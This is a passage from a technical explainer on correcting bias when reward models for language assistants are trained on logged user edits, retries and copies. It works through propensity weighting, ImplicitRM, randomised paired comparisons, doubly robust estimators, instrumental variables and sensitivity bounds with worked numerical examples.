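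A and B can become a pair in two ways. The model may write A and the user edit it into B, or the model may write B and the user edit it into A. Given that the pair is in the data, the chance that B is the preferred text is

P(B beats A) = πref(A) · q(B | A) / [πref(A) · q(B | A) + πref(B) · q(A | B)]

Replacing the ratio of edit rates by the ratio of ideal probabilities makes the reference terms cancel, which leaves the Bradley–Terry formula:

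P(B beats A) = σ((c(A) − c(B)) / β)

Suppose β is 0.1, and a long email would need changes to half its text and a short one to 30 per cent. The short email should then be the edited version in σ(2) ≈ 88 per cent of the pairs that contain both emails.

The formula needs edits in both directions. Misra and colleagues construct an artificial user who meets the assumption by choosing the best text with some fixed probability and otherwise picking at random from all the texts. With ten texts and a fixed probability of one half, this user changes a given worse text into the best one 55 per cent of the time and makes the reverse change 5 per cent of the time, a ratio of 11. Given the best text, the user still replaces it with a worse one 45 per cent of the time. Real users who like a draft mostly leave it alone, so the log may contain too few reverse edits to estimate the ratio.

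Now suppose that two equally common groups receive draft emails. Frequent editors get round to revising 90 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of those revisions end with the short version of the email. Rare editors revise 10 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of theirs end with the long version. (A revision can end with the version that the user started from.)

| Group | Chance of revising | Long draft becomes short | Short draft becomes long |
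|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent editors | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Rare editors | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The pooled ratio is 0.37/0.13 ≈ 2.85, which would give short emails a lead of ln 2.85 ≈ 1.05 points. But the two groups have exactly opposite tastes, so the ratio for the population should be 1. Dividing each group's rates by its chance of revising gives (0.8 + 0.2) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 1. Checking the balance assumption would not reveal the problem, because with only two texts, some ideal policy fits any pair of edit rates, including the pooled ones.

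The correction also reduces precision here. If 1,000 people each get one draft and half of the drafts are long, frequent editors change 225 drafts and rare editors change 25. With weights of 1.11 for frequent editors and 10 for rare editors, these 250 edits have an effective sample size of 90.

The chance of revising is hard to estimate because the log has the same entry for a user who didn't bother to check the draft as for one who checked it and liked it. A developer might estimate it from the share of drafts each group changed. If 90 per cent of drafts are long, that share is 66.6 per cent for frequent editors and 2.6 per cent for rare editors. Weights based on those figures would turn the ratio of 2.85 into 0.55 and wrongly favour long emails. In this example, the developer can get the right figures by adding the two rates in each row of the table, since 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.9 and 0.02 + 0.08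 = 0.1. This requires a record of the drafts that nobody changed, and enough of both long and short drafts.

A ratio of 1 is correct on average but doesn't fit either group, so the reward model still needs any stored context that shows which group a user belongs to.

### Experiments with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues' experiments with hidden preferences compare ways of training on edits, not ways of weighting them. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the summaries and emails, and the larger Qwen3 32B edited them. The training data contained 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. A "strong" user applied every preference in each edit, while a "weak" user applied only some. The test user was always strong.

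The table shows how much editing the trained models' answers needed, as a share of each answer's length. Lower is better. The share can exceed 1 when the user rewrites everything and adds more.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on the edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
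| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Fine-tuning depended heavily on the quality of the edits, as the theory predicts, because a model that copies edited texts can only be about as good as those texts. In theory, partial edits should harm DPO less because it learns from the direction of each change, and its email results were the same for both users. But it did badly on summaries, and the researchers had to cut off text that the DPO and combined models repeated until they reached the length limit.

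The method in the last row tries each trained model and then favours the one whose answers have needed the least editing, with a bonus for models it has rarely tried. It did not come first in any of the four columns, but it was never more than 0.159 behind the best method. The largest gap was 0.161 for the combined loss and 0.870 for DPO. The overall pattern was similar when Llama 3.3 70B simulated the test user.

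None of this tests what happens when groups with different preferences edit at different rates. The weak user made smaller changes than the strong user but had the same preferences, and replacing the model that simulated the user did not change those preferences. A direct test would pool edits from two simulated users with opposite preferences, one of which skips most of its edits, and compare weighted with unweighted training.

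### Users who like an answer but don't react

In the pooled example, the developer can at least see who edited. With signals such as copying, as noted earlier, a missing reaction can mean either approval or dislike. ImplicitRM, the method by Wang and colleagues, estimates how likely each is. It divides responses into four groups:

| | User is disposed to act | User isn't disposed to act |
|---|---|---|
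| User likes the response | Copied | Not copied |
| User dislikes the response | Not copied | Not copied |

Only the copied group is visible in the log. ImplicitRM trains two estimators, which both read the prompt and the response. One predicts the probability Ŷ that the user likes the response, and the other predicts the probability T̂ that the user is disposed to act. If a response wasn't copied, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

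Ŷ(1 − T̂) / (1 − Ŷ · T̂)

Suppose Ŷ, the estimated chance that the user liked a response, is 0.6. T̂, the estimated chance that a user copies a response they like, might be 0.9 for a factual answer. The chance that the user liked an uncopied answer is then 0.06/0.46 ≈ 13 per cent. For a remark in a casual chat, T̂ might be 0.1, and the chance rises to 0.54/0.94 ≈ 57 per cent.

Training repeats the following steps:

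1. Use the current estimates of Ŷ and T̂ to calculate the probability that each uncopied response belongs to each of its three possible groups. Copied responses always belong to the copied group.
2. Train the preference estimator with these probabilities as labels. The uncopied remark from the casual chat would count as 57 per cent liked and 43 per cent disliked.
3. Train the other estimator in the same way, to predict whether the user was disposed to act.
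4. Recalculate the group probabilities with the updated estimators.

The preference estimator becomes the reward model. Wang and colleagues prove that its loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, meaning that on average it equals the loss the developer would get from users' true preferences. Their derivation also assumes that, for a given prompt and response, whether a user likes the response is independent of whether the user is disposed to act.

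A developer can't confirm from a log of copies that the group probabilities are correct, because the log shows only how often people copy each kind of response, which is the product Ŷ · T̂. If people copy a response 30 per cent of the time, 60 per cent may like it and half of those copy it, or 30 per cent may like it and all of them copy it. Swapping the two estimates would fit the log equally well. The developer therefore needs outside evidence, such as explicit ratings from a random sample of users who didn't copy anything.

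Wang and colleagues simulated feedback using three datasets with known ratings, splitting each at its median into liked and disliked responses. They set the probability that a user would act at 1 for liked responses and 0.5 for disliked ones, then randomly hid or revealed positive feedback until a chosen share of the liked responses had it. The table shows R² on test data with the true labels, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

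| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied response as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Weighting, multi-task version | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Best doubly robust method (weights plus a model of the outcomes) | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Best other method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

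Simple weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues explain that the weighting methods still treated uncopied responses as disliked. Reweighting a pair changes how much it counts, but doesn't correct a wrong label or remove the context added to a mined pair.

Both parts of ImplicitRM improved its results. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when the researchers assumed that no uncopied responses were liked, and to 0.65 when they stopped training the estimator of who acts. The advantage over treating uncopied responses as disliked was largest when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, it was about 0.65 when 10 per cent of liked responses had feedback, and about 0.10 when 90 per cent did. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model later trained with the reward model scored 0.93 for safety on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, compared with 0.91 with the best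 rival and 0.84 when the reward model treated uncopied responses as disliked.

But the simulation does not test the situation that motivates the method, where the chance of feedback depends on whether the user asked a factual question or was chatting. In the simulation, that chance depended on whether the response was liked. The results therefore show that ImplicitRM can handle missing positive feedback, but they provide little evidence that it can learn which tasks lead people to copy responses.

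ImplicitRM doesn't supply missing context either, so the developer still has to store the diet with a copied chickpea recipe.

### Deterministic logging

Logging is deterministic when the same input always leads to the same logged choice. Whether a developer can then estimate propensities depends on whether that choice comes from the model, the user or the product.

If the model always writes its most probable answer, that answer has a propensity of 1 and every other answer has a propensity of 0. Reweighting cannot show how users would have reacted to answers they never saw. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that the learned policy can then remain worse than the best possible one, even with unlimited data. When they made their old system gradually less random, the new policy beat it as long as some randomness remained. Once they multiplied the old system's scores by 16 or more, which made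 its choices nearly certain, the new policy did only as well as the old system's top choices.

In the edit experiments by Misra and colleagues, the writing model always chose its most probable next token, so each context produced only one draft. The derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that the model sometimes writes A and sometimes B in the same context, but such a log never contains both cases. The trained model has to make up for this by generalising from similar contexts.

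Users can respond differently to the same output. Given the same recipe, one person may simply retry while another gives an explanation. Joachims and colleagues rely on this kind of variation, so their search engine can rank results in a fixed order while it collects training data. They needed randomness only for a seven-day experiment to estimate the propensities. Before showing the results, the system swapped the top one with the result at a randomly chosen position among the first 21. If people clicked on a result 12 per cent as often in a lower position as at the top, the propensity there was 12 per cent of the propensity at the top. These ratios are enough because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranking comes out best.

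For retries, the developer can estimate propensities by counting, as in the example, or by training a classifier to predict from the original prompt and response whether a retry will be plain. The classifier mustn't use the user's next message, because it could then recognise plain retries perfectly and give each a propensity of 1. All the weights would then be 1, and reweighting would have no effect. Estimates from counting are uncertain too. With 40 plain retries out of 800, changing the propensity by one standard error moves the weight from 20 to about 17 or 24.

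A product rule can also make the user's behaviour deterministic. If the interface shows the "regenerate" button only after long prompts, short prompts may have no plain retries. The propensity for those prompts is then zero, so the log fails the overlap condition.

Hager and colleagues examine how far a model can make up for such gaps by using similar cases. If a search result always appears in the same position, adding a point to its relevance score and subtracting one from the position score leaves every predicted click unchanged, so the two scores can't be separated using the log. They can be separated if the same result appears in different positions, or if similar results do and the relevance score changes smoothly from one to the next. In simulations with a million user sessions, models that used the features of each result recovered the position effects even when no result changed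 position, but a model with a separate score for every result couldn't. For the "regenerate" button, this means that the developer may learn something about prompts just below the length limit from prompts just above it, but little about very short ones.

The features have to include whatever guided the logged choices. When Hager and colleagues let the logging system use 136 features and gave the new model only 100 of them, the estimates were wrong, and the error grew as the logging became less random. Weighting each result by one over its chance of appearing in its position reduced but didn't eliminate the error when the logging was partly random. It didn't help when the logging was fully deterministic.

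## Correcting for context that the logs did not record

A user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with butter and pecorino, and edits it to use olive oil and breadcrumbs instead, without giving a reason. A developer comparing the two texts can see which ingredients changed, but not whether the user is vegan, is allergic to milk or had run out of cheese. The developer therefore can't add the need to the prompt, write a rival recipe that meets it, or weight users by how common the need is. The developer can only collect new comparisons in which the hidden need couldn't have favoured either text in advance, or calculate how far it could have distorted the old ones.

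### Randomised logging

To collect such comparisons, the product generates two answers instead of one for a small random share of retries. The same model generates both, with the same prompt, conversation and settings. The user sees them side by side in random order, without labels, and picks one. The user may still have an unstated need, but both answers were generated without information about it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call randomised collection the gold standard for preference data.

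The product should randomly select which retries to include before it processes the user's message, with a probability that the developer sets and records. If it includes 2 per cent of retries, each included retry stands for 50. The developer knows this weight exactly, but has to estimate the propensity of a plain retry from the log.

The product can't offer a choice of answers when a user makes a manual edit, because the user is already rewriting. To cover people who edit, the product can show two drafts at the start of a random share of conversations. That sample also includes people who would have accepted the first answer without comment, like the 951 out of 1,000 who never reacted in the earlier example.

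The choices measure the average preference, among the people in the sample, between two answers that the current model might write. In the earlier example, good writing was worth 1 point, so if two recipes meet the hidden need equally well, the better-written one should win 73 per cent of the time. Sometimes one recipe will suit the need better by luck, but that luck is unrelated to the writing, so it can only shrink the estimated weight on writing, as explained earlier.

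The choices don't measure how much the missing information would have improved the answers, since the model wrote both answers without it. They also provide little evidence about answers that the model rarely writes. If 1 per cent of its pasta recipes are vegan, only about 20 of 1,000 choices will include exactly one vegan recipe. The developer can collect more evidence by instructing the model to make one of the two recipes vegan in a random share of cases. The two answers then come from different instructions, but the users who see them are picked at random, so the comparison still shows how the whole group feels about vegan recipes.

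### The cost and size of the sample

Suppose a product handles 100,000 retries a day and offers a choice of two answers in 2 per cent of them. If the second answer takes 20 seconds to read, users together spend about 11 extra hours a day reading. The developer also pays to generate 2,000 extra answers a day. If users make a choice in 40 per cent of these cases, the product collects 800 choices a day.

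To estimate a win rate to within a margin d at 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs at most 0.96 / d² choices.

| Aim | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a win rate to within 3 percentage points | About 1,070 |
| Estimate a writing weight of 1 to within 0.14 points | About 1,000 |
| Have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference of 52 to 48 | About 4,900 |
| Do the same for a group that makes up 5 per cent of users | About 98,000 |

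At 800 choices a day, the third aim takes six days and the fourth takes four months. A developer who cares about a small group should offer its members the choice more often and record the higher rate.

Users who skip the choice bring back some of the selection bias that the design removes. The product should record every skip so that the developer can compare skip rates across prompt types and weight the choices accordingly. As with plain retries, weighting won't correct for impatience that the log doesn't record. For some requests, such as those about a medical emergency, a second answer could confuse the user. The product should never show one for these requests, so the results don't apply to them.

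### Using a small sample to correct a large log

A few thousand choices may be too few to train a reward model, but the log might contain 100,000 mined pairs. Mixing the two sets hardly helps. If vegan recipes win 95 per cent of 100,000 mined pairs and 23 per cent of 1,000 random pairs, they win 94 per cent of the combined set.

The developer can instead train a reward model on the log and use the random choices to measure its mistakes. Let ĝ be the reward model's predicted chance that a user prefers the first of two answers, and let V be 1 if the user does and 0 otherwise. The developer generates N pairs of equally informed answers that nobody has judged, and has n pairs that users have judged. The corrected win rate is

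(1/N) Σ ĝⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Vᵢ − ĝᵢ)

The first term is the reward model's average prediction. The second is its average error on the random choices.

Suppose that for half of the prompts, users 80 per cent of the time prefer an answer that names an audience, and for the other half they do so 20 per cent of the time. The true average is 50 per cent. A reward model trained on mined pairs predicts 90 and 40 per cent, which average 65 per cent. On the random choices, its predictions are 15 points too high on average, so the corrected figure is 65 − 15 = 50 per cent.

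The random choices alone would also average 50 per cent, but the log makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 choices and a very large N, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points without the reward model and 1.3 with it. The developer would need about 1,540 choices to reach the same precision without the log. The reward model improves precision, even though it is wrong about both halves of the prompts, because it correctly predicts in which half users like the detail more.

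A reward model that reversed the order, predicting 40 per cent for the first half and 90 per cent for the second, would still give a corrected figure of 50 per cent on average. But the standard error would rise to 2.2 points, which is higher than if the developer ignored the log. The developer can check for this before using the reward model by comparing the variance of V − ĝ with the variance of V.

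### The doubly robust formula

The simple correction works when the random sample contains the kinds of answers the developer wants to evaluate. If a new assistant would write those answers in different proportions, the developer also needs weights. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* introduced a formula for this to language-model training in 2024. It uses ratings of single texts instead of choices between two:

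value of the new model = (1/n) Σ [p_new(yᵢ) / p_exp(yᵢ)] · (sᵢ − ĝ(yᵢ)) + (1/m) Σ [p_new(ỹⱼ) / p_gen(ỹⱼ)] · ĝ(ỹⱼ)

- yᵢ is a text that the experiment showed to a randomly chosen reader, and sᵢ is that reader's rating.
- p_exp(yᵢ) is the probability with which the experiment showed that text, and p_new(yᵢ) is the probability that the new model would write it. Their ratio is the inverse propensity weight described earlier.
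- ĝ is an outcome model, which predicts the rating from the text. The developer can train it on the confounded log.
- ỹⱼ is one of m further texts that nobody has rated. A fixed model writes them with probability p_gen, and the outcome model predicts their ratings.

The second sum is the outcome model's prediction of what the new model will achieve. The first sum corrects that prediction using the outcome model's errors in the experiment.

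In the pasta case, let the rating be 1 if the recipe suits the user and 0 if it doesn't. Cheese recipes suit 80 per cent of users and vegan ones 20 per cent. The experiment shows each kind half the time, and the new assistant would offer cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its true value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An outcome model trained on retries wrongly predicts 0.10 for cheese and 0.95 for vegan recipes, so it expects 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.27. The correction is

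0.5 × (0.8 / 0.5) × (0.80 − 0.10) + 0.5 × (0.2 / 0.5) × (0.20 − 0.95) = 0.41

Together they give 0.27 + 0.41 = 0.68. Suppose the developer mistakenly believes the experiment showed cheese 60 per cent of the time.

| Outcome model | Experiment's probabilities correct | Experiment's probabilities wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Trained on retries | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because it is right on average if either the outcome model or the probabilities are right. If the outcome model is correct, its errors average zero whatever the weights are. The first sum corrects the outcome model's errors if the probabilities are correct. A developer who ran the experiment knows the probabilities, so even an outcome model as confounded as a retry log would only add noise.

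### A test with a deliberately wrong outcome model

The 2024 paper uses the name causal preference optimization (CPO) for training with the weights alone, and doubly robust CPO for training with the full formula. The researchers compared both with training on the outcome model's predictions alone, which resembles ordinary RLHF. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two datasets. The first contained social-media comments that people had marked as hateful or not, and the aim was to write less hateful text. The second contained readers' ratings of how much randomly assembled arguments persuaded them that the United States should support protesters in Hong Kong. GPT-4 then compared the models' outputs on 2,000 prompts per dataset.

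| Method | Win rate against the outcome model alone, hate speech | Win rate against the outcome model alone, Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| Doubly robust CPO | 56.0% | 48.2% |

Each figure has a margin of about 2 points. The outcome model helped on hate speech, which is fairly easy to recognise. On the Hong Kong texts, the outcome model was a simple regression on word categories. It predicted the ratings poorly, and plain CPO beat the doubly robust version in 55.9 per cent of direct comparisons. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a bad reward model left the average correct but made the estimate noisier.

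For the confounding test, the researchers negated every Hong Kong rating in the outcome model's training data, so that the most persuasive texts had the lowest scores. They left the ratings in the weighted part unchanged. For each method, they compared, on 600 prompts, a model trained normally with one trained using the negated data. With the outcome model alone, the normal version won 54.6 per cent of the time, so the false ratings made the model worse. With doubly robust CPO, the normal version won only 45.6 per cent of the time. Plain CPO has no outcome model, and two runs were about even, at 50.5 per cent.

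The test supports the claim that the formula protects a model from a confounded log. The researchers leave open why false ratings improved doubly robust CPO. In theory, false ratings should cause no change on average and probably more noise. The original outcome model may already have been making results worse, or the gap may partly reflect variation between training runs, which a single control pair can't rule out. The judgements were also noisy. On 200 Hong Kong comparisons, human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.17), and agreement between GPT-4 and the annotators was similar (0.22).

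The guarantee also depends on known probabilities, but in the experiments the researchers estimated them with a fine-tuned language model because this worked better in practice. A product that picks between two stored drafts at random can avoid estimating them, because each draft has a probability of exactly one half.

### From ratings to pairs

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt the formula to choices between two answers. Their target is the chance that users prefer an answer from a new model π to one from the reference model πref. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two logged answers and w(Y) = π(Y | x) / πref(Y | x), each comparison contributes

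½ · average over new answers y of [ĝ(y, Y₁) + ĝ(y, Y₂)] + ½ · [w(Y₁) − w(Y₂)] · [V − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)]

The first part predicts how often new answers would beat the logged ones, and the second part corrects that prediction. Suppose the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write Y₁ and half as likely to write Y₂, and ĝ predicted a 60 per cent chance that Y₁ would win. The correction is ½ × (2 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.30 if the user chose Y₁, and ½ × (2 − 0.5) × (0 − 0.6) = −0.45 if the user chose Y₂.

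The estimate is correct in large samples if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. RLHF with a separate reward model depends on that reward model being correct, and DPO depends on the reference policy being correct. The result assumes that both logged answers were drawn independently from the same policy for the same prompt, which is true of randomised choices but not of pairs mined from edits and regenerated answers.

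When the log omits a user's need, mined pairs make both the model of the assistant's answer probabilities and the preference model wrong. Suppose an assistant writes a vegan recipe 20 per cent of the time after a bare request and 99 per cent of the time once it knows the diet. If the log omits the diet, the developer will divide by 0.20 instead of 0.99 and count the revised recipe about five times too heavily. The preference model will also be wrong because it was trained on data from the same vegan users. Double robustness protects against an error in either model but not in both, so applying the formula directly to mined pairs gives no protection.

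Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, combine a small trusted dataset with a large biased one. The biased labels in their work come from AI judges. They correct the DPO loss as follows:

corrected loss = average loss on the large set with the judge's labels − weighted average on the small set of (loss with the judge's label − loss with the trusted label)

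The judge has to label both sets because the second term measures how its mistakes change the loss. A developer can't ask the users behind a mined log to judge the random pairs, but a reward model trained on the log can replace the AI judge. It labels both a large set of new, equally informed pairs and the pairs that users have already judged. If the same assistant writes both sets for the same mix of prompts, every weight is 1. Otherwise, the weights adjust for differences between the answers in the two sets, and a developer who doesn't know the weights can estimate them by training a classifier to tell the sets apart.

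Xia and colleagues also show how the judge's accuracy affects the number of trusted labels needed. Under their stronger conditions, the error from the small set grows with √(ν / n), where n is the number of trusted labels and ν is the share of pairs on which the judge disagrees with the trusted label. With 5 per cent disagreement, 1,000 trusted choices therefore keep this error as low as 7,000 would with 35 per cent. Removing the worst mined pairs before the reward model trains on them reduces the number of users who have to choose.

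They tested the method on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, with judges that they had biased towards the first answer, longer answers and the judge's own style. The judges agreed with the trusted labels 63 to 67 per cent of the time. The corrected methods did better than simply mixing the labels and came close to training with trusted labels for all the data. But by default, 20 per cent of the data had trusted labels, far more than a product could collect by interrupting 2 per cent of retries. The trusted labels also came from other models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 for summaries and dialogue. The experiments show that the correction can remove a known bias, but not how well it handles real users with unstated needs.

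### Training a reward model to disregard the confounder

Some developers have only an old log and can't run an experiment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried changing the reward model instead. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between assistant answers, with one part about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. In their version, each user cares about one of these objectives. A parameter, ρ, sets how strongly the type of prompt correlates with the user's objective. At ρ = 1, everyone who sends the first type of prompt wants a helpful answer, and everyone who sends the second wants a harmless one.

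An ordinary reward model can fail to separate the user's objective from the type of prompt, and so learn to recognize harmless answers only in replies to dangerous questions. The adversarial model adds a second network that predicts the user's objective from the reward model's internal representation of the text. Training improves the second network's predictions while changing the representation to make them less accurate. The representation then has to rely on features that matter for an objective across all types of prompt.

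When some prompts of each type came from users with the other objective, the adversarial model did better on mismatched cases than the models without the second network. At ρ = 1, when none did, it lost this advantage and all three models scored just under 55 per cent. The training data then had no examples of users who wanted helpful answers judging replies to dangerous questions, and adversarial training can't make up for that missing data.

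Informed retries are closer to the harsher test, since the revised response almost always suits the user's need better. The method also assumes that the developer knows each user's objective during training. For the user who replaced the cheese without saying why, the second network would have no recorded objective to predict. Adversarial training is therefore a way to handle recorded context with partial overlap. It can also make the model worse when a prompt is a good clue to the user's need, because the model may discard that clue.

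### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable is an event that changes the factor a developer wants to study, is unrelated to users' hidden needs, and affects the outcome only through that change. Economists use such events in place of experiments when they can't assign people to a treatment themselves.

Suppose a product asks a random half of users, before the first answer, whether there is anything the recipe should take into account. With the question, 30 per cent of users mention a need, and without it 10 per cent do. In the first group 74 per cent are satisfied with the recipe, and in the second 70 per cent. If the question affects satisfaction only by bringing out needs, then

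effect of stating a need = (74 − 70) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 20 percentage points

Comparing people who stated a need with people who didn't would give a different figure, because the two groups want different things. Asking the question at random avoids that comparison. The result applies only to users who state a need because they were asked, not to those who would have mentioned their diet anyway or would never mention it. It also depends on the question not discouraging anyone from stating a need.

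Small violations can bias the estimate substantially. If the question annoys people enough to lower satisfaction by 1 point on average, the true gain from stating needs is 5 points instead of 4, and the true effect is 25 instead of 20. Weak instruments also give imprecise estimates. With 10,000 users in each half, the estimate of 20 has a margin of error of about 6 points. If the question raised the share who state a need by 2 points instead of 20, the margin would be about 62 points, too wide to be useful.

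The table applies the conditions to events that occur in ordinary products.

| Event | Unrelated to users' needs? | Affects the verdict in only one way? | Credible instrument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | No, since people ask for weekday dinners and party food at different times | No | No |
| Slow server that prompts a retry | Doubtful, since servers slow down at busy hours | No, since waiting annoys users | No |
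| New model version for random users | Yes | No, since the version changes accuracy, length and tone together | Only for the version as a whole |
| "Regenerate" button hidden from random users, so that more of them explain what they want | Yes | Doubtful, since users may resent the missing button | Weak |
| Question about needs for random users | Yes | Mostly, if the question is short | Yes, for the value of stating a need |
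| Random choices in the model's sampling | Yes | Yes, since users see only the resulting text | Yes, for differences between complete answers |

The developer randomised every credible event in the table. When a developer can randomise, offering users a choice between two answers is usually simpler than using an instrument and needs fewer assumptions. An instrument is more useful for behaviour that the developer can encourage but can't impose, such as users saying what they need.

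Published work on alignment doesn't include an instrument for retries. Frauen and colleagues cite a 2024 instrumental-variable framework by Yu Xia and colleagues. It addresses biases that a model's training data and prompts introduce into its outputs, and adjusts training according to how the reward changes when the model changes. It doesn't identify an event that changes what users add to a retry without also reflecting what they need.

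### How much hidden context could change the result

A developer with no experiment and no instrument can still calculate a range of possible values. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem of unrecorded context with the video game Pong. A skilled player hits the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. The researchers trained a second player on recordings that hid the opponent, so centre shots looked better than they were. The skilled player's view of the opponent has the same role as the pasta user's diet.

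The recordings don't show what would have happened if the skilled player had acted differently, so their method assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state for each action the player didn't take. It then looks for the policy that does best under those assumptions. This method beat the standard one in all twelve Atari games they tried.

The same reasoning gives very wide limits for a retry log. Of the 1,000 people who got a cheese recipe, 30 vegans asked for a change. If all 30 preferred the vegan recipe that followed, at least 3 per cent of the 1,000 prefer it. The other 970 never judged a vegan recipe, so based on the log alone, the share could be anywhere from 3 to 100 per cent.

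To get a narrower range, the developer has to limit how strongly hidden context could have acted. Suppose the revised response (y1) wins 80 per cent of comparisons. The odds in its favour are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If hidden context could have multiplied or divided the odds by at most Γ, the corrected odds lie between 4 / Γ and 4 × Γ. With Γ = 3, they lie between 1.33 and 12, so the corrected win rate lies between

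1.33 / (1 + 1.33) ≈ 57 per cent and 12 / (1 + 12) ≈ 92 per cent

| Largest factor, Γ | Lowest corrected win rate | Highest corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden context) | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 3 | 57% | 92% |
| 4 | 50% | 94% |
| 7 | 36% | 97% |

The preference can reverse once the factor exceeds 4, the observed odds. A developer can report that threshold without choosing a value for Γ, and readers can judge whether hidden context is likely to be that strong.

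The effect of recorded context is a rough guide to how much unrecorded context could matter. In the earlier test, showing a reward model the user's feedback multiplied the odds in favour of the follow-up answer by about 7 on WildChat and 4 on LMSYS. If unrecorded needs in a product were as influential as that feedback, an 80 per cent win rate (odds of 4 to 1) wouldn't establish which response most people prefer. Much of that feedback may have been stronger than a typical unstated need, because users took the trouble to write it. The developer can get better evidence by assigning similar pairs to users at random and comparing the odds of their choices with the odds in the log.

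A factor of 3 is far too small for the vegan recipe. Vegans chose it 95 per cent of the time, so Γ = 3 would give a range of 87 to 98 per cent. The true share among everyone who asked was 23 per cent, which requires a factor of about 68. A single limit for a whole log will therefore be too large for changes of wording and too small for diets, allergies and other needs that determine the choice. The developer should set a separate limit for each type of event.

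The range also leaves out sampling error. With 400 comparisons, an observed win rate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points. With this margin included, Γ = 3 gives a range of 51 to 94 per cent, and the preference can reverse at a factor of about 3.2 instead of 4.
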